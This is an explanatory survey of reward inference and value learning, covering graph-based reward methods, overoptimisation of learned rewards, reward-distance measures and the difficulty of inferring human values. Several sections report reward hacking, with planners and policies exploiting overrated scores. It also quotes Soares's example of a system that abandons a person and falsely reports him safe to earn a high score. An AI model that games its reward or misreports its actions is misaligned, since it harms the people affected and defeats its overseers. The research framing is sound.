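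The test runs quickly, in time proportional to the number of links. It can help in designing experiments. For example, Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist studying mice in a maze to give the mouse the option of staying still. An analyst can also use the test to learn in advance when demonstrations won't be enough and some labels will be needed. The theory covers worlds where each action has only one possible outcome. Kim and colleagues give an example with random outcomes where the reward can't be recovered, and leave the general case open.

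Klissarov and Precup (2020), in *Reward Propagation Using Graph Convolutional Networks*, also link states that can follow one another, but they do so to speed up learning for an agent that already receives rewards from its environment. A neural network spreads information about rewarding states along the links, and is penalised when it gives neighbouring states very different values. This penalty has the same form as the one that label propagation minimises.

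TRAIN uses the inferred numbers as rewards, whereas Klissarov and Precup use theirs as a potential. An algorithm would count rewards twice if they were already spread along transitions, and using a potential avoids this. If the network gives A a 0 and B a 1, the shaped reward for (A, go) is 0.9, so the agent gets a signal as soon as it heads for B.

If the network gets the two rooms the wrong way round, the shaped reward for (A, go) is −1. The agent may avoid this action at first, but going to B is still worth −1 + 9 = 8, compared with −1 for staying in A forever. An error in the graph slows learning but doesn't change the best policy. In Klissarov and Precup's experiments, the method sped up learning in small grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots. The method doesn't reduce ambiguity about what anyone wants, because the reward is already given.

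### A graph of candidate movements

Maximum-entropy IRL is hard to compute for robot arms because it compares the demonstrated movement with all the movements the person could have made instead, and an arm with seven joints has far too many to consider. In *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation* (2015), Byravan, Monfort and colleagues replaced the continuous space of arm positions with a graph. Each node is a position of the whole arm, sampled around the straight line from the start to the goal, and each link joins two nearby positions. Their graphs had 210,000 nodes with 15 neighbours each.

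The algorithm replaced each human demonstration with the path through the graph that followed it most closely. It then learned a cost, the opposite of a reward, as a weighted sum of about 100 features, such as the distance to obstacles and the tilt of the hand. Finally, it used the graph to find rough paths with a low cost and smoothed them into movements the arm could carry out.

In one task, the robot had to carry a cup of water upright without passing over a laptop or other electronics. People gave about 50 demonstrations per task. On test scenes, the human movements were above electronics 2.1% of the time. The figure was 17.3% for a standard planner that accounted only for smoothness and obstacles, and the learned cost function reduced this to 1.2%. When Byravan and colleagues tried to learn the cost function without the graph, the algorithm didn't converge.

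The graph contributed less after learning. Smoothing random starting paths under the learned cost gave 3.1%, not much worse than starting from the graph's paths, so the graph's main use was to make the learning possible. It did not help rule out other costs that fit the same demonstrations. The researchers narrowed these down by assuming that the cost depends only on the arm's position in the scene, through features they had chosen. Demonstrations in different scenes may also have helped, much as demonstrations in different environments do.

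### Graphs of objects

Graphs can also represent the contents of a single state. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) turns each frame of a video into a graph of objects and their interactions. Its method, GraphIRL, then matches corresponding stages of different videos and uses progress through the task as the reward. The graph leaves out details such as textures, so the method can learn from videos that look very different, including videos of people. When a real robot had to push an object, the learned reward led to better results than a hand-written one.

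In *Graph-Based Reward Learning and Automatic Subtask Discovery for Long-Horizon Manipulation* (2026), Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues developed a similar method. A neural network converts each graph into a list of numbers, and the reward is the negative of the distance between that list and the goal's list. The reward is highest at the goal, so an agent gains nothing by staying just short of it. They tested several rewards on a simulated task in which a robot moves objects into matching regions.

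| Source of the reward | Robot included in the graph summary | Robot left out |
|---|---|---|
| GraphIRL | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Protopapa and colleagues' method | 33.3% | 94.6% |

A policy trained on the simulator's hand-written reward succeeded 85.0% of the time. A policy trained on the best learned reward did better, but only after the researchers had removed the robot from the data. Protopapa and colleagues explain that the robot's own movement is often the largest change between frames and is a poor indicator of progress.

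Removing it required a human judgement about which changes matter, which the videos alone didn't supply. Every object graph depends on a judgement of this kind. With an object graph, fewer videos are needed and they can vary more, but the graph can't show which of two features was the goal if both are present in every successful video.

*Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this ambiguity by combining an object graph with one demonstration and some labels. In its example, someone moves a triangle to a spot between a circle and a square. The goal might have been to put it between them, close to both, to the left of one, or close to one and anywhere relative to the other. All of these goals fit the demonstration, but they lead to different actions when the objects start somewhere else.

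GEM represents a goal by the links that matter between pairs of objects. Each link may ignore either the direction or the distance between its two objects. GEM first uses adversarial IRL to fit a reward to the demonstration with every link included. It then proposes a change, such as dropping the link between the circle and the square, and arranges the objects in a way that scores well under the new reward and badly under the old one. If a person says the arrangement is acceptable, GEM keeps the change. Otherwise, it rejects the change.

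The graph makes this practical by limiting the number of possibilities. Three objects have three possible links. Each link can be absent, or present with any combination of the two simplifications, so it has five options. That gives 5³ = 125 candidate graphs, ignoring the exact reward on each link. Seven yes-or-no answers could identify the right one if each answer halved the remaining candidates. Without such a structure, the person might have to judge arrangements from across the whole space of possible positions.

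Netanyahu and colleagues tested GEM on eight tasks with simulated answers to its questions. The reward learned from the demonstration alone did not lead to the goal in new environments, and adding the answers improved the reward greatly. The choice of questions also mattered, because GEM with randomly chosen questions failed to learn a reward that worked across all the tasks.

Three people then answered 30 questions each on a ninth task. GEM correctly inferred that only the distance between two circles mattered, not the direction. The test was small, the goals were simple arrangements of shapes, and the participants had been told the correct answer. The answers also record only whether an arrangement is acceptable, so they can identify the goal but don't measure how much better one acceptable arrangement is than another, or how bad it would be to knock something over on the way.

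## What happens when the inferred reward is optimised

Researchers usually measure the error in an inferred reward as an average over the logged state-action pairs. A policy trained on that reward visits pairs in different proportions. It favours pairs with high inferred rewards, including those whose rewards are overestimated.

### Small average errors and large losses

The average error can be small even when the errors on a few pairs are large, as with the 20 collisions in a log of a million pairs. Optimising the inferred reward may produce a policy that favours exactly those pairs.

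Suppose room B of the two-room world also has a button. Pressing it keeps the agent in B and earns a true reward of 0, but the inferred reward for pressing is 10. Presses make up 0.1% of the log, and all other inferred rewards are correct, so the average error over the log is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. For an agent in B, pressing forever has an inferred return of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, compared with 10 for staying. The agent therefore presses the button at every step and earns a true return of 0. The average error over its steps is 10, a thousand times the average over the log.

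TRAIN couldn't infer a reward of 10 from labels between 0 and 1, but a slightly higher inferred reward than the alternatives is enough for a policy to favour an action. Suppose pressing the button damages the robot and has a true reward of −9.1. If TRAIN infers 0.9 for pressing and 0.8 for staying, the agent again presses forever. Its true return is −91, although a return of 10 was possible.

The regret, which is the true return lost by not following the best policy, is 10 in the first example and 101 in the second. To relate regret to error, write J for a policy's true return and Ĵ for its inferred return. Let π∗ be the best policy and π̂ the policy with the highest inferred return. Then

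J(π∗) − J(π̂) = [J(π∗) − Ĵ(π∗)] + [Ĵ(π∗) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher inferred return than π̂. Each of the other two is at most the average error on the pairs that policy visits, with later visits discounted, divided by 1 − γ. So

regret ≤ (average error along π∗ + average error along π̂)/(1 − γ)

This bound doesn't include ε, the average error over the log. That error is useful for bounding the regret only if the log covers the state-action pairs the two policies visit. If neither policy visits any pair more than C times as often as the pair occurs in the log, the regret is at most 2Cε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.2 × C. In the first button example, C is at least 1,000, so the bound is at least 200 and rules out very little.

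### When low error guarantees low regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if every state-action pair has some chance of appearing in the data. In a simple version of the argument, the rarest pair makes up a share p of the data. An average error of ε then allows an error of at most ε/p on any single pair, so the regret is at most 2ε/((1 − γ)p). If the rarest pair is one in a million and γ is 0.9, keeping the regret below 1 requires an average error below 0.00000005.

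Few reward models are that accurate, so Fluri and colleagues also ask what can go wrong at a fixed error ε, measured as a fraction of the range of the true reward. Suppose the state-action pairs that a bad policy visits make up less than ε of the data. A reward function that differs from the true reward only by assigning its maximum to all of those pairs has an average error below ε. Under this function, the bad policy earns the maximum at every step, so no policy scores higher. A cap on inferred rewards, like TRAIN's, wouldn't rule out such a function, because its rewards never exceed the true maximum.

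Collecting different data may not help either. Suppose there are more than 1/ε bad policies and no two of them visit the same state-action pair. The fractions of the data that cover each policy's pairs add up to at most 1, so at least one policy's fraction is below ε, however the data is collected. With ε = 0.01, 101 such policies are enough. A program that writes text can probably go wrong in far more than 101 unrelated ways.

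These worst-case results show that a dangerous reward function can pass the error test, but a particular learning method won't necessarily produce one. TRAIN's smooth rewards exclude many of the functions in the proof, which helps if the smoothness assumption holds.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the one that generated the data. The policy then maximises

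expected inferred reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where the KL divergence measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. For a single choice, the solution is

π(a) proportional to π_ref(a) × exp(r̂(a)/β)

where r̂ is the inferred reward. Suppose the reference policy takes a bad action 0.1% of the time, and the inferred reward mistakenly rates it 10 higher than all the others, which are equal.

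| β | New probability of the bad action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95.7% |
| 2 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

A large β keeps the bad action rare, but it would also keep a rare action rare if that action really was better by 10. One version of CRR, the learner used with TRAIN, weights logged actions by exp(advantage/β). This gives the same formula, with the estimated advantage in place of the reward.

Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems persist with regularisation, the general name for such penalties. A sufficiently low error still guarantees low regret, but for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions allow large regret. In the example above, the average error is only 0.01 because the reference policy generated the data and rarely took the bad action. The exponential can easily outweigh that low probability.

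### Comparing two reward functions directly

When the true reward is known, as in a simulator, researchers can compare it with the inferred one without training a policy. Mean squared error, the obvious measure, can rank inferred rewards in the wrong order. The table gives three examples from the original two-room world, with the squared error averaged over the four pairs.

| Inferred reward | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, go | Squared error | True return from A | STARC distance |
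|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 9 | 0 |
| Shaped | 0 | 9 | 0 | −10 | 45.5 | 9 | 0 |
| Blurred | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 1.03 |

The blurred rewards come from the labeller whose camera couldn't distinguish the rooms. They have the smallest squared error of the three sets, but they are the only ones that lead to a bad policy.

The last column uses a measure from *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023). One version computes the advantage of every state-action pair under any fixed policy, such as acting at random, once for each reward function. Potential shaping does not affect these advantages, because the changes it makes to the rewards and the values cancel. Each list of advantages is then divided by its overall size to remove differences of scale. The measure is the distance between the two resulting lists, which ranges from 0 to 2.

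For the true reward, a random policy's values are 2.25 in A and 2.75 in B, so the advantages are −0.225, 0.225, 0.725 and −0.725. The doubled and shaped rewards give the same advantages after division. The blurred rewards give 0.25, −0.25, 0.25 and −0.25, which wrongly favour staying in A.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on regret. If someone replaces one policy with another that the inferred reward rates at least as highly, the loss in true return, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible true returns, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such replacement, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the distance. These guarantees apply to the environment whose transitions were used to calculate the distance,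 so the shaped reward's distance of zero doesn't make it safe after room A is rewired.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier measure, EPIC. It removes shaping using average rewards over a chosen distribution of states and actions, without using the transition probabilities. It then converts the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. Skalse and colleagues criticise EPIC because it can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments and found a correlation with regret of 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the comparable STARC measure.

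STARC is harder to estimate in continuous tasks. In a simulated reaching task, the estimate was 0.90 for a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping, although the correct value is 0. The estimate for the negated reward was 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the two rewards correctly.

Estimates of these distances also depend on the pairs used to compute them. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a maze where an agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. They designed a reward, Mirage, that matches the true reward except near a spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared Mirage with rewards learned from synthetic data.

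| Reward function | EPIC distance, random moves | EPIC distance, random and expert moves | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Data collected by moving at random rarely include the mirage, so Mirage looks better on them than the reward learned from labels. Adding expert moves extends the data to the route around the wall, which exposes the error. Gleave and colleagues recommend using data that cover all plausible transitions, and their regret bound contains a coverage factor much like C above.

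### The squared errors reported for TRAIN

The mean squared errors reported for TRAIN can make its rewards look worse than they are. TRAIN's averaging pulls rewards towards the middle. If, in a task that never ends, the averaging turned every reward r into 0.5 × r + 2, the squared error might be large, but the ranking of policies would stay the same and the STARC distance would be zero.

Squared error also depends on the scale of the reward. Rewards go up to 10 per step in Meta-World and up to 1 in the DeepMind Control Suite, so an error of a tenth of the maximum reward gives a squared error of 1 in Meta-World and 0.01 in the Control Suite. The link that Qu and colleagues found between error and the number of dimensions is therefore hard to interpret unless the rewards are on a common scale.

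Since the simulator provides the true rewards, a researcher could estimate a STARC distance for TRAIN by computing a fixed policy's advantages under the true and inferred rewards. The estimate would cover only the logged state-action pairs, not other pairs that a new policy might visit.

### Learned scores that rise while true returns fall

Recent experiments with robots have produced large losses of this kind. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied robots that generate many possible plans and score them with a reward model learned from human preferences. Their tasks included controlling the simulated half-cheetah and hopper, with crowd-sourced labels, and opening a drawer and sliding a plate in Meta-World.

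Searching harder for high-scoring plans cut the true return by up to 76%, even though the reward model predicted 75% to 97% of held-out labels correctly. With human labels, the planner opened the drawer in none of its 20 runs, while the cloned policy it started from had opened it in all ten of its own.

The more plans a planner considers, the more likely it is to find an overrated one. If one plan in a thousand has a score that is far too high, a planner that considers ten plans will find such a plan about 1% of the time, and a planner that considers a thousand will find one about 63% of the time. If it finds one, it will choose it. The measured accuracy doesn't fall as the search grows, because the held-out labels stay the same.

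*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in a language model trained on medical questions. The training reward was an imperfect substitute for quality, though it came from written marking criteria rather than being inferred from labels. A separate "gold" score stood in for true quality. Both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the training reward had reached 72% and the gold score had fallen by a few points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

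Depending on the errors in the inferred reward, more optimisation can improve true performance throughout, make it worse from the start, make it better and then worse, or make it worse and then better. Harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects. For example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every output's score makes the scores inaccurate but doesn't affect which output is best.

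### Staying close to the data

One remedy is to limit how far a policy can move from its reference. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit should depend on the amount of data. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A learner sees M comparisons between responses, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most K, its average true reward can rise by at most

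σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

If there are 300,000 comparisons and p is 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4 and the greatest possible gain is about 3.6σ. Allowing a divergence above 6.4 can't raise this limit, but it gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the logarithm to 8.7, but the limit to only 4.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on language models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. The specific numbers don't apply to TRAIN, because the mathematical model assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, which is the opposite of the smoothness assumption.

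Bakshi and Bose propose a limit that depends on how wrong the scores are. They have people rank 100 pairs of the planner's proposals and use the results to estimate how much the scoring errors vary. The larger this variation, the less the planner relies on the scores. If the errors vary more than the scores, no improvement can be guaranteed. The limit was the safest fix they tested, but on the two Meta-World tasks it kept only 86–94% of the cloned policy's return, so ignoring the learned reward would have worked better there.

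### Pessimism about uncertain rewards

Another remedy is to subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each inferred reward and optimise the result. In the first button example, suppose the inferred reward for pressing is 10, with an allowance of 12 because the log contains few presses, and the inferred reward for staying is 1, with an allowance of 0.1. The adjusted rewards are −2 and 0.9, so the agent stays.

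This changes what the data have to cover. Suppose every lower figure really is at or below the true reward. The chosen policy's true return is then at least its pessimistic return, which is at least the pessimistic return of the best policy. So

regret ≤ (average gap between the true and lower rewards along π∗)/(1 − γ)

The bound no longer includes the error along the chosen policy. In the example, the regret for an agent in B is at most 0.1/0.1 = 1, however wrong the inferred reward for pressing is. The data need to cover what the best policy does, but not every bad policy that might look attractive. Banghua Zhu and colleagues proved a related result in 2023 for rewards learned from comparisons. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, a policy trained on the ordinary estimate can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, if the data meet a coverage condition.

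The allowances must be large enough, which is hard to ensure for rewards inferred from a graph, because the Gaussian-field variance does not depend on the labels' values. In the second button example, the allowance might be only 0.05 if presses closely resemble many labelled pairs. Pressing would then still look better than staying, although its true reward is −9.1.

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an online series, lists a more general version of this problem among its research questions: how best to optimise a reward function that is known only to lie within a certain distance of the right one.

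### Fresh labels on the new policy's behaviour

An analyst can also let the new policy act, label what it does, infer the rewards again and retrain. In the first button example, the new log would consist almost entirely of presses, so even a few labels would reveal the mistake. With TRAIN, the analyst would have to add the new pairs to the graph and repeat the inference. Letting the new policy act gives up the safety of offline learning, and in a hospital the policy could harm patients before anyone had labelled the results.

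Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the approach on language models over four rounds. In each round, they sampled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from the current policy and used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the better answer in each pair. They trained a much smaller reward model on these labels and then trained the policy on that model's scores for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

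The gap between learned and gold scores tended to shrink from round to round, but the improvements faded after three rounds for most methods. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every version. Keeping the labels from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting from the original policy in each round was reliable, but policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

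Wolf and colleagues used a gold model that applied the same standard in every round. Human labellers may change their standards when the policy changes, as the people training the virtual dog did, so fresh human labels could correct less than the gold model's did.

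## From an inferred reward to human values

The rewards discussed so far are for single tasks, such as opening a drawer or crossing a maze. Value learning can also mean learning what a person wants overall, so that a machine could act well in situations nobody anticipated when collecting the data. This requires assumptions about people that can't be learned from the data, and labels provide only some of them.

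### One task or everything a person values

In an early definition from 2011, a value learner is an agent that can learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function, provided its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function. Unlike a reward function, which scores single steps, a utility function rates whole outcomes.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why a task's stated goal may not be enough for a very capable system. A machine told to rid patients of cancer without harming them could still steal resources or kidnap test subjects, because the goal doesn't mention either. Soares quotes Stuart Russell's warning that an optimiser will often push any variable missing from its objective to an extreme value. For example, a delivery robot whose objective includes only delivery time will double its speed to save one minute, however many pedestrians it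 frightens.

Less capable systems with a limited range of actions need much less. Researchers used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this as the largest published real-world application its authors know of. Drivers have a fair idea of what they want from a route, and a bad recommendation usually delays them by only a few minutes.

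Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* places two kinds of value learning at opposite ends of a spectrum. A narrow learner works out that someone is trying to schedule an appointment. An ambitious one learns her long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing them after her death. The article concludes that researchers have been too quick to dismiss the narrow kind. People with good assistants could form and carry out sophisticated plans of their own, so help with short-term goals might be enough.

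Ambitious value learning is more demanding because people's behaviour shows only a small part of what they care about. Someone may care whether a rainforest survives without ever making a choice that affects it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem. He argues that human values have a rational structure, so a machine can infer some of them from others. For example, someone who values her health and believes that swimming improves it has a reason to value swimming, even if nobody has seen her swim. This approach seems most promising for things people value as means to something else. It is less clear how the approach would reveal a basic value that isn't connected to known ones.

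### The same behaviour from opposite values

All such inferences start from some observed behaviour, and behaviour depends on how a person chooses as well as on what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the way of choosing a planner. A planner p is a rule that turns a reward function R into a policy:

p(R) = π

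An analyst sees only π and has to work out both p and R. In the two-room world, a person who goes when in A and stays when in B could have any of the following combinations of p and R.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Perfect: picks the policy with the highest return | 1 for staying in B, 0 otherwise |
| Perverse: picks the policy with the lowest return | −1 for staying in B, 0 otherwise |
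| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for "go" in A and "stay" in B, 0 otherwise |
| Indifferent: follows this policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |

A machine that acted on the second row would try to keep her out of B. If the first row is true, keeping her out would reduce her return from 9 to 0.

Watching her in more environments can't separate the first two rows. If someone rewires room A, the perfect chooser presses "stay" to reach B, and so does the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann define the opposite of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Reversing both the planner and the reward therefore gives

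−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

and the two minus signs cancel in every environment. This makes the problem worse than potential shaping, which a second environment can often resolve.

Without any assumption about the planner, every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and behaves the same way regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

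When many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long. Any planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour also reproduces it, so describing the pair takes at least about 1,000,000 bits. The greedy and indifferent pairs add only a few instructions to that program, perhaps 100 bits.

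A sensible account of her would also have to record which of her choices were mistakes and how serious they were. If that took 5,000 bits, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit would favour the indifferent pair by a factor of 2⁴⁹⁰⁰. The perverse version differs from the sensible account only by two minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible account is longer. They support this with examples such as an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

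The result about opposite rewards needs only a programming language in which reversing a planner and a reward is easy to write, so it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the greedy and indifferent pairs, but an analyst could still treat the person as greedy in some states and indifferent in the rest.

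People can judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, which the two call normative assumptions. One example is that a person who tries and fails to reach a goal probably didn't want to fail.

Evidence from inside a person's head might help show what they want, but it would need interpreting. In a poker example from the literature, Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. Alice calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because of his confident manner. If Alice were a program, one could read the code to see whether it calls when she is likely to win or when she is likely to lose. But the reader would still have to know that a variable named "probability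 of winning" represented that probability, and human brains have no named variables.

### Unlimited data

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what she wants. He calls this the "easy" goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle, and argues that it is still wide open.

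The table already predicts her perfectly, so more accurate predictions don't help. A machine that used the table to copy her would play chess exactly as well as she does and make the same blunders. To play better, it would need information about which of her moves were mistakes. This is why Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair". Models are usually trained by rewarding accurate predictions, and this doesn't help separate the good part of her decisions from the bad part.

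He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company, where people's choices have consequences far outside any simple domain. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants only narrow value learning, since recommending routes requires a roughly accurate model of drivers rather than a theory of human rationality.

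### When the model of the person is wrong

In practice, an analyst picks a model of how people choose and hopes it is close enough. Misspecification is a mismatch between this model and how people actually produced the data.

Suppose a woman wants to give up smoking but lights a cigarette on 60% of evenings. An analyst who assumes that she is a noisy chooser with λ = 1 infers that smoking is worth log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 more to her than abstaining. Watching her for another year would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. If she smoked on only 30% of evenings, the analyst would infer that abstaining is worth 0.85 more to her, which ranks the two actions correctly, though the size of the difference might still be wrong.

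Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved general results about such mismatches in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as showing that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. The noisy model still leads to the best policies if, and only if, people take the best action more often than any other, so it works for the smoker who gives in on 30% of evenings but not for the one who gives in on 60%.

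Small mismatches between the model and a person's behavior can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose pressing a button would injure a worker's colleague, and she regards pressing it as 100 units worse than leaving it alone. Under the noisy model, she would almost never press it, but once in a thousand times her elbow slips and hits it. The analyst's model is wrong about only 0.1% of her actions, but the analyst infers a difference of log(0.999/0.001) ≈ 6.9 instead of 100.

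Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that in tasks with continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the model of human behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. A slightly wrong model can therefore still give a nearly correct reward, but an analyst needs some reason to think that those conditions hold.

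### Modelling mistakes explicitly

One reply is to include people's mistakes in the model. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and giving immediate rewards too much weight. Such a model could treat the smoker's evening cigarette as a lapse if she also throws away her cigarettes every morning.

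The smoker's behaviour alone doesn't establish that her morning choice shows her real values. She could also be someone who enjoys smoking and has fits of guilt at breakfast. The modeller has to make a normative assumption about which choices count as lapses. Most people would say the morning choice shows her real values, partly because she says she wants to stop.

A more flexible approach starts from the noisy model and uses a learning algorithm to adjust the planner to fit what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such attempt promising. It assumes that people are nearly rational, which rules out the perverse planner, and learns the details of their mistakes from the data.

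### Learning the link from labelled examples

Schwarzer and colleagues collect examples of behaviour for which the reward function is already known and train a neural network to predict the reward from the behaviour. They call this supervised reward inference (SRI), and it lets them avoid writing a model of human error.

The network has two parts. The first converts a set of recorded movements into a short list of numbers that represents the task. The second takes this list and a state and predicts that state's reward. Training minimises the squared error between the predicted and known rewards. When someone new demonstrates a task, the network takes her recorded movements as input and produces a reward function, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise.

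TRAIN needs labels for the task at hand. SRI needs labels from many other tasks, but none for the new one.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, SRI's prediction approaches the average of the true rewards among people who behave in the observed way. For example, if 80% of the people who made a certain gesture in the two-room world wanted the agent in B and 20% wanted it in A, the network would learn a reward of 0.8 for B and 0.2 for A. Maximising this average also maximises the expected true return, because returns are sums of rewards. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the average, that the labelled states cover the whole state space, and that the training examples come from the same distribution as the new behaviour.

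That last assumption answers Armstrong and Mindermann. If the training examples included as many perverse people as sensible ones, the average of R and −R would be zero and SRI would learn nothing. It succeeds when perverse people are rare in the examples or behave in some recognisable way.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm from Meta-World, controlled by scripts instead of people. In some tests, the script always made the arm reach for the wrong place, which in the most extreme case was the mirror image of the goal. Methods that assume competent demonstrators failed as the offset from the goal grew, while policies trained on SRI's rewards stayed nearly optimal. A demonstrator's errors are easy to interpret if they are consistent and there are enough examples with known goals.

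Other tests used gestures towards the goal or a hand that drew a circle around a wrong position. The scores below measure how close the hand or object was to the goal on average. A score of 1 means it was at the goal throughout, and 0 means it was no closer than at the start.

| Task and behaviour | Labelled states | SRI | Best imitation method | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object, gestures | 12.8 million | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
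| Reach a point, misleading circles | 8,000 | 0.50 | −0.93 | 0.96 |
| Reach a point, misleading circles | 12.8 million | 0.93 | −0.93 | 0.96 |
| Move an object, misleading circles | 8,000 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Move an object, misleading circles | 12.8 million | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

SRI had a somewhat unfair advantage in this comparison, because the imitation methods had no labelled examples and so couldn't learn what a circle meant. Still, the result shows that a machine can learn to interpret behaviour that isn't an attempt at the task. Someone could score 8,000 states by hand, but that many were enough only for the simpler task. Schwarzer and colleagues also found that if the labelled states missed regions a policy might explore, the policy could exploit errors in the inferred reward there.

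Inferring human values is harder than inferring the goals of robot arms. In Meta-World, the experimenters chose the goals, so they knew the right answer for every training example, but nobody has a set of people whose overall values are known. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that for complex goals, people could label the goals, rewards or preferences behind observed behaviour. SRI would then learn to agree with those labels, so it could be no more accurate about people than the labels.

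### What labels add

Labels don't avoid the problem of planners, because giving a label is also something that a person does. If someone says that staying in B is worth 1, nobody needs to infer that from her movements. But Christiano's table records what she would do after any observation, so it already contains every answer she would give to "how good is this action?", and inferring her values from the table is still hard.

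Labels help because the analyst takes the labeller at her word, instead of asking which combination of values and planner would make her write "1", as he would for her other behaviour. This is a normative assumption, and usually a sensible one. But every method in the earlier sections, including TRAIN, would infer the wrong reward from a labeller who wrote −1 whenever she meant 1, or from one who sincerely misjudged what was good for her.

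Relying on a labeller's judgement means accepting the limits of her knowledge, as with the evaluator who couldn't see the hidden error messages. In Soares's example, a system abandons the operator's friend somewhere dangerous instead of taking him to safety, spends what it saves on the operator, and reports to her that he is safe. If she believes the report, she will give what the system did a high score.

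The labels also depend on her state of mind at the time. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of questions. Averaging over many sessions can remove some of this variation, but not an effect that is the same in every session, such as the influence of a questionnaire that always asks about cost before safety.

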